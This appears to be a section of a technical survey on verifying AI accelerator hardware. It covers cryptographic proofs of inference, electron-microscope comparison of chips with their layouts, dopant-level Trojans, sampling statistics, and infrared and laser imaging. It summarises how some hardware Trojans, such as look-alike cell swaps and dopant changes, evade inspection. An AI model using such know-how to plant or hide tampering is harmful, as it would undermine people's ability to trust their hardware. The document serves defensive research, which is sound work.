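Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the figures for FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic built with academic and industry partners. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. Merbaum and colleagues put FlashProve's time for a prompt of about 1,000 tokens at 58.8 seconds.

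At these prices, an owner who has the weights can still check results far more cheaply with a second vendor's accelerator. Proofs are worth the expense mainly when the weights are secret, and Sable isn't yet suitable for that case. Solberg warns that Sable's proofs would reveal private weights after about 20,000 uses. FlashProve hides the weights but handles at most 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof covers only the next token.

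Both systems avoid the floating-point problem by proving an integer version of the model. In one test, Sable's integer version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider that serves the original model but proves the integer one will therefore produce mismatches even without a Trojan, so it has to serve the same integer version that it proves.

Proofs also take too long for some uses. A car that misreads a stop sign would act on the error before a one-minute proof was finished, but a trusted processor running Freivalds' test can check each layer before the car acts.

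## Imaging finished chips to find added logic

Checking results exposes a Trojan only after it changes an answer, but imaging can find circuitry that a foundry added before that happens. The owner destroys a few chips to photograph their circuits with an electron microscope, then compares the images with the layout the designer sent to the foundry. On an ASIC, this can reveal added logic that attestation misses.

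### A test with altered design files

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this comparison on four complete chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre manufacturing generations, each with smaller features than the last. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the researchers had both the chips and the original design files.

*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, explains that the researchers could not add gates to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead. In some places, he replaced a logic cell in the file with a filler cell, which only occupies empty space, so that the real chip appeared to contain added logic. In others, he swapped one logic cell for another, as if the foundry had substituted a different gate. Each chip had four apparent additions and six apparent replacements at random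 positions. The blue team had to find these 40 differences among 3.4 million cells without knowing what or where they were.

Altering the file is a fair substitute for altering the chip, because a comparison only checks for differences between the two. But the changes were random and did not form working Trojans, so the test measured how well the blue team could spot changes to individual cells, not how well they could find a deliberately hidden Trojan.

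### From a packaged chip to a list of differences

An inspector first removes the package. According to Karadağ and colleagues, most packages are plastic, and laboratories usually dissolve them with acid. They can mill off a metal lid. They often also cut through a spare chip to learn the thickness and material of each layer.

The transistors are at the bottom of the chip, under a stack of metal wiring. To see the whole circuit, an inspector has to photograph each layer and then remove it by etching, polishing or ion beam, starting from the top. The surface has to stay flat, or the process will leave residue in some places and cut into the next layer in others. The blue team only needed to see the cells, so they worked from the back, milling and then chemically etching the silicon until the cells were visible.

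Each microscope image covers a tiny area, so the team took several thousand overlapping images and stitched them together with software. To align the result with the design file, they mirrored it, because they were viewing the chip from behind, and corrected a slight distortion from the stitching.

Finally, the software cut out each cell's image and compared it with the file. If the file showed a filler cell, the software looked for vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots in logic cells. If the file showed a logic cell, such as a NAND gate, the software compared the image with a reference cell of the same type and flagged it if the two looked too different. It also compared the positions of the vias for cell types that were easily confused.

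### What the blue team found

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 h | 23 h | 53 h | 36 h |
| Computing time | 2 h | 3 h | 5 h | 4 h |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. All three misses were replacements on the 28-nanometre chip. The team also raised 517 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 was real. An analyst can often resolve a false alarm by looking at one small picture, whereas following up an alarm from a bitstream screen can mean recovering a netlist. Debris or dust affected 161 cells, and on the smallest chip a single hair could hide a whole row.

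These results are encouraging for finding a Trojan like HAMLOCK. Its smallest pair of circuits occupies 71.3 square micrometres in a 45-nanometre process, enough room for about 60 cells at the density of the 40-nanometre chip. Finding all 16 added cells is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 17%, but an inspector would be very unlikely to miss all 60 cells unless dirt covered the whole area.

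### Cells that look the same

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reanalysed the same images with a better reference for each cell type. To build each reference, the researchers aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then checked whether another cell type fitted an image better than the one named in the file. This method found all 24 replaced cells. False alarms from the replacement test fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where bright flaws in the images looked like vias.

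Even perfect images of this kind could not distinguish every cell. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns, and the 40 and 90-nanometre libraries had one such pair each. Most of the pairs were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes on its input, and an inverter, which reverses it. The researchers used two processor layouts, which they did not manufacture, to show that replacing two or three cells with their look-alikes could disable the checks that keep ordinary programs out of protected memory.

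An attacker would find it harder to hide a targeted Trojan in an accelerator this way. A permanently inverted gate in the arithmetic would cause errors on ordinary images too, so an accuracy test would probably reveal it. The researchers acknowledge that adding a trigger would take many more swaps.

Designers can also leave the ambiguous cells out of their circuits. An attacker could still insert one, but it would no longer match any cell that belonged there. Excluding all five pairs from the 28-nanometre processor increased its area by only 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%.

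### Inspecting a chip without its layout

With a trusted layout, the inspector only has to check whether each cell matches the one in the layout file. Without it, they have to reconstruct the circuit by identifying every cell's function and tracing every wire through all the metal layers. They then have to interpret the resulting netlist, which is as difficult as interpreting one recovered from a bitstream.

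Mistakes also do much more damage in reconstruction than in comparison. A speck of dirt that hides one cell during a comparison affects only that cell, but a misread wire during reconstruction can join two unrelated signals or disconnect part of the circuit. Karadağ and colleagues say that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, because a preparation error can permanently destroy a layer. Recognition software tuned for one chip often works badly on another, and they consider some manual correction unavoidable.

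Most buyers don't have the layout, so they would need the designer's cooperation. Even then, comparing images of the chip with the layout would miss a Trojan already in the design, as attestation would. Photographing only the cells would also miss wires an attacker had rerouted between them.

### The gap to current AI chips

Published research on recovering circuits from chips is well behind current manufacturing. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers that disclosed which chip generation they studied. Most studied chips from the 180 to 28 nanometre generations, introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that manufacturers introduced around 2012. None covered the newest type, gate-all-around transistors, introduced around 2022.

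Leading data-centre AI chips use FinFETs or newer transistors, so the results from the four test chips do not show that the same inspection would work on them. Cheap devices whose accelerators use older processes are closer to the test chips. Government and commercial laboratories may be ahead of the published research, but outsiders can't assess secret methods.

Size is another obstacle. Imaging just 0.962 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need roughly 3.4 years to image a chip of 800 square millimetres, about the size of the largest data-centre GPUs. Several microscopes could share the work, and faster ones exist, but smaller features also require more detailed images, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels.

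### Why one clean sample may not be enough

Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so the owner has to infer from the inspected chip that the others are clean. This is reasonable if the foundry altered the masks, the stencils that print the circuit, because every chip made with those masks carries the same change. Inspecting one chip well could then expose the Trojan in the whole batch.

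The inference is much weaker if someone altered only some of the chips, for example by using a second set of masks for part of the order or swapping chips in transit. If a fraction *p* of a large batch is altered and the owner picks *n* chips at random, the chance of including at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of chips are altered, inspecting one chip has a 1% chance of finding an altered one. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires inspecting 299 chips, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. At 36 hours each, imaging them would occupy one microscope for about 15 months. If only one chip in 1,000 is altered, the owner needs to inspect 2,995 for the same chance.

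These figures assume that the inspector recognises every altered chip. An inspector who misses half, as the blue team did with the replacements at 28 nanometres, would need to examine 598 chips instead of 299. Even if a perfect inspection finds all 299 chips clean, the alteration rate could still be as high as 1% at the same confidence level, which would mean 100 altered chips in a fleet of 10,000 cars. The owner also has to choose the sample, because a dishonest supplier could provide only clean chips.

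### Changes below the wiring

Some Trojans need no extra cells or wires. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed only the dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how each region of silicon conducts. This can make an existing gate's output constant without altering the shape of any transistor or wire.

Becker and colleagues designed a Trojan that changes the dopants in some transistors, and applied it to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The Trojan held some of the stored bits constant, which made 128-bit random numbers much easier for the attacker to guess. The numbers still passed the generator's built-in self-test and a standard suite of statistical tests. They argued that ordinary optical inspection would not show the change and that checking the dopants across millions of transistors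 seemed impractical.

A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can reveal the dopants. They examined a 180-nanometre test chip that used the same principle to hide its functions from competitors. The microscope's beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it supplies, leaving a positive charge. Electrons from the surrounding silicon replace the missing ones more easily in some dopant arrangements than in others. Contacts that receive too few replacements stay charged, pull electrons back and look dark, while the rest look bright.

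All four possible arrangements were distinguishable, so such Trojans are visible in principle. Finding them takes more work, though, because the inspector has to expose the layer of contacts just above the transistors and may need four times the magnification, which means up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that a small encryption circuit would take 77 images at ordinary magnification, so it could take up to 1,232 at the higher magnification. Even so, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* predicts that uniform dopant-sensitive imaging of a whole chip will be costly and difficult.

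The random number generator was an unusually good target because nobody knows in advance what it should output. An accelerator's output has a correct value, so a stuck gate in its multiplier array would be much easier to notice by comparing results.

### Looking through the silicon

Non-destructive imaging would avoid the sampling problem, because owners could inspect the same chip they intend to use. Huang (2023) introduced IRIS, which shines infrared light through the back of a chip and photographs the chip with a lightly modified digital camera. With simple optics, the light's wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres limits the detail to roughly a micrometre. The average cell on the 28-nanometre test chip is about 0.8 micrometres across, so IRIS would show large blocks but not individual gates.

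Huang combines the images with the chip's self-tests. The tests check the small details, while the images rule out a hidden circuit large enough to fake the results. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* applies the same reasoning to memory, using the images to set an upper limit on how much a chip contains. An undeclared memory large enough for a second copy of a neural network should be visible, but the few hundred bits needed for 30 replacement weights probably would not be.

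X-rays can also image a chip's wiring in three dimensions. Commercial laboratory machines typically resolve details between 300 nanometres and 1 micrometre, while *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports imaging 160-nanometre features. That is still too coarse to identify the cells of a 28-nanometre chip by their vias. Synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays, resolve much finer detail, but few chip owners could use one for routine checks.

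### Why an image of an FPGA does not show its accelerator

Imaging a blank FPGA could reveal a Trojan that the foundry added to the chip, but not one in a bitstream loaded later. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, point out that an FPGA's physical layout does not depend on its configuration. A clean accelerator and one infected with FINN-Tro use the same transistors and wires, and differ only in the bits held in the configuration memory. In most FPGAs, those bits are lost when the power goes off, so they are gone before the chip is imaged under an electron microscope.

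Krachenfels and colleagues instead examined FPGAs that were powered and configured. They stopped the clock, made the supply voltage rise and fall at a fixed frequency, and scanned the back of the chip with a laser. The reflected light varies differently depending on whether a transistor is on or off, so the image shows the configuration even if the Trojan is dormant. They detected small changes on 28- and 20-nanometre chips, including one in a single LUT.

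This method leaves the FPGA intact and works without readback or the bitstream, but it requires a laboratory microscope and an earlier image of a configuration known to be clean, taken with the clock stopped at the same point.
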